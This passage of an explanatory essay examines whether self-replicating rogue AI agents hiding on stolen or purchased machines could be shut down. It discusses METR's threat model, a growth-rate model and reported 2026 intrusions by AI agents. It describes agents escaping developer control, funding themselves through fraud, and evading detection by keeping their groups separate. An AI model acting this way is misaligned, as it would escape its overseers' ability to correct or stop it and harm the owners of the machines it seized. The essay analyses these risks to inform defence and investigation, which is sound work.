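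In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a group of 16 agents has a 10% chance of success per attempt and needs 20% for gains to balance losses. Because cooperation helps only slightly in this example, the group doesn't reach 20% until it has about 463 agents. A clean-up that cut such a group from 600 to 400 would turn growth into decline, so removing many machines at once could make the group shrink when the same removals spread over months would not. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy model and don't claim that any real group of agents is near such a threshold.

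### Could anyone shut down a hidden population?

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) was an early attempt to work out whether authorities could stop agents like these. In its scenario, agents escape their developer's control, make money through crimes such as email fraud, and spend it on computing power for more copies. The agents run on many hidden groups of machines, and METR argued that authorities would struggle to find and shut down every group. It also found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication.

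The argument depends on keeping the groups separate. If police raid one group and find nothing that leads to the next, they have to start again, while the remaining groups replace what was lost. This can work for people, since some criminal hacking networks survive years of effort by well-funded agencies.

METR's agents buy their computing power, so investigators could follow the payments. A stolen machine leaves no payments to trace, but its owner can turn it off without a court order, so the thief has to hide from the owner as well as the police.

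*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR and restates its conclusion more strongly, arguing that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI system can replicate reliably. This holds only for agents that spread faster than people find them. Shutting down a server always removes the copy on it, and if owners do it quickly enough to keep rT below 1, it eventually removes the whole population.

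*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that no single party can order a shutdown across many companies' systems, so nobody can enforce one once a population of agents is loose. The measures it suggests, such as limits on spending and on the number of agents, apply to an organisation's own agents before they get loose. Air and colleagues also conclude that there would be "no single off switch", but they add that a rogue version of a leading company's model would need to steal or recreate the model's weights, and might need large amounts of specialised hardware. An agent built on a smaller open-weight model has neither problem, though it would probably be less capable.

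The events of 2026 don't settle the question. In July, AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion itself and analysed it largely with its own AI tools, so defenders can automate their work too. But these were OpenAI's agents, and they coordinated through a message board on OpenAI's internal systems, according to Crawley and Tanaka. OpenAI had the power to stop them, but no company would have that control over a self-hosting agent.

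A 2026 METR report examined whether agents inside AI companies could start running without permission. According to BestHub's summary, *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR concluded that they could do so on a small scale, but that the attempt would probably fail if the company actively investigated or tried to shut it down. This is encouraging for a well-resourced company that controls all its own machines, but it is much weaker evidence about thousands of owners who each control a few and don't know that the others have a problem.

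There is still no public report of a population of agents that sustains itself on stolen machines. Crawley and Tanaka describe their work as a prediction made before anyone has observed such a population grow.

### When one detection exposes many machines

METR's argument is weaker if the groups have something in common. Copies of one agent might use the same start-up scripts, contact the same addresses or create accounts in the same way. An investigator who finds one copy can turn these shared traits into signatures and search for the rest, and a cloud provider can run that search across all its customers in a few hours.

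The rT model shows how much this could help. With r at 0.2 and T at 21 days, suppose that each time an owner discovers a copy, the evidence leads to four others, so that every discovery removes five machines. Machines then disappear five times as fast:

21 ÷ 5 = 4.2 days

0.2 × 4.2 = 0.84

The population now declines, although no owner has become better at detecting intruders. If each discovery led to only one other machine, the dwell time would be 10.5 days and rT would be 2.1, so the population would still grow.

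Crawley and Tanaka assume that the share of agents lost stays the same as the population grows, but they note that agents in a larger population could be detected more often. Investigators would have more copies to compare, and a mistake by one copy could expose others. If the share lost rose quickly enough, growth would level off even with plenty of machines left to steal.

Cooperation would make this more likely, because copies that share discoveries have to exchange messages, and those connections would appear in network records. Sharing helps a large group break into more machines in Crawley and Tanaka's model, but it could also help investigators find the group's members. Copies that never contacted each other would be harder to link, but each would have to work without the others' help.

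Even if providers share evidence, signatures for popular models and serving programs would still match innocent customers. A provider can search only its own cloud, so it would have to share its findings with competitors, universities and companies that run their own servers, and some of them would not read the warning. A match only locates a machine, and its owner still has to go through the whole sequence, starting with the stolen key.
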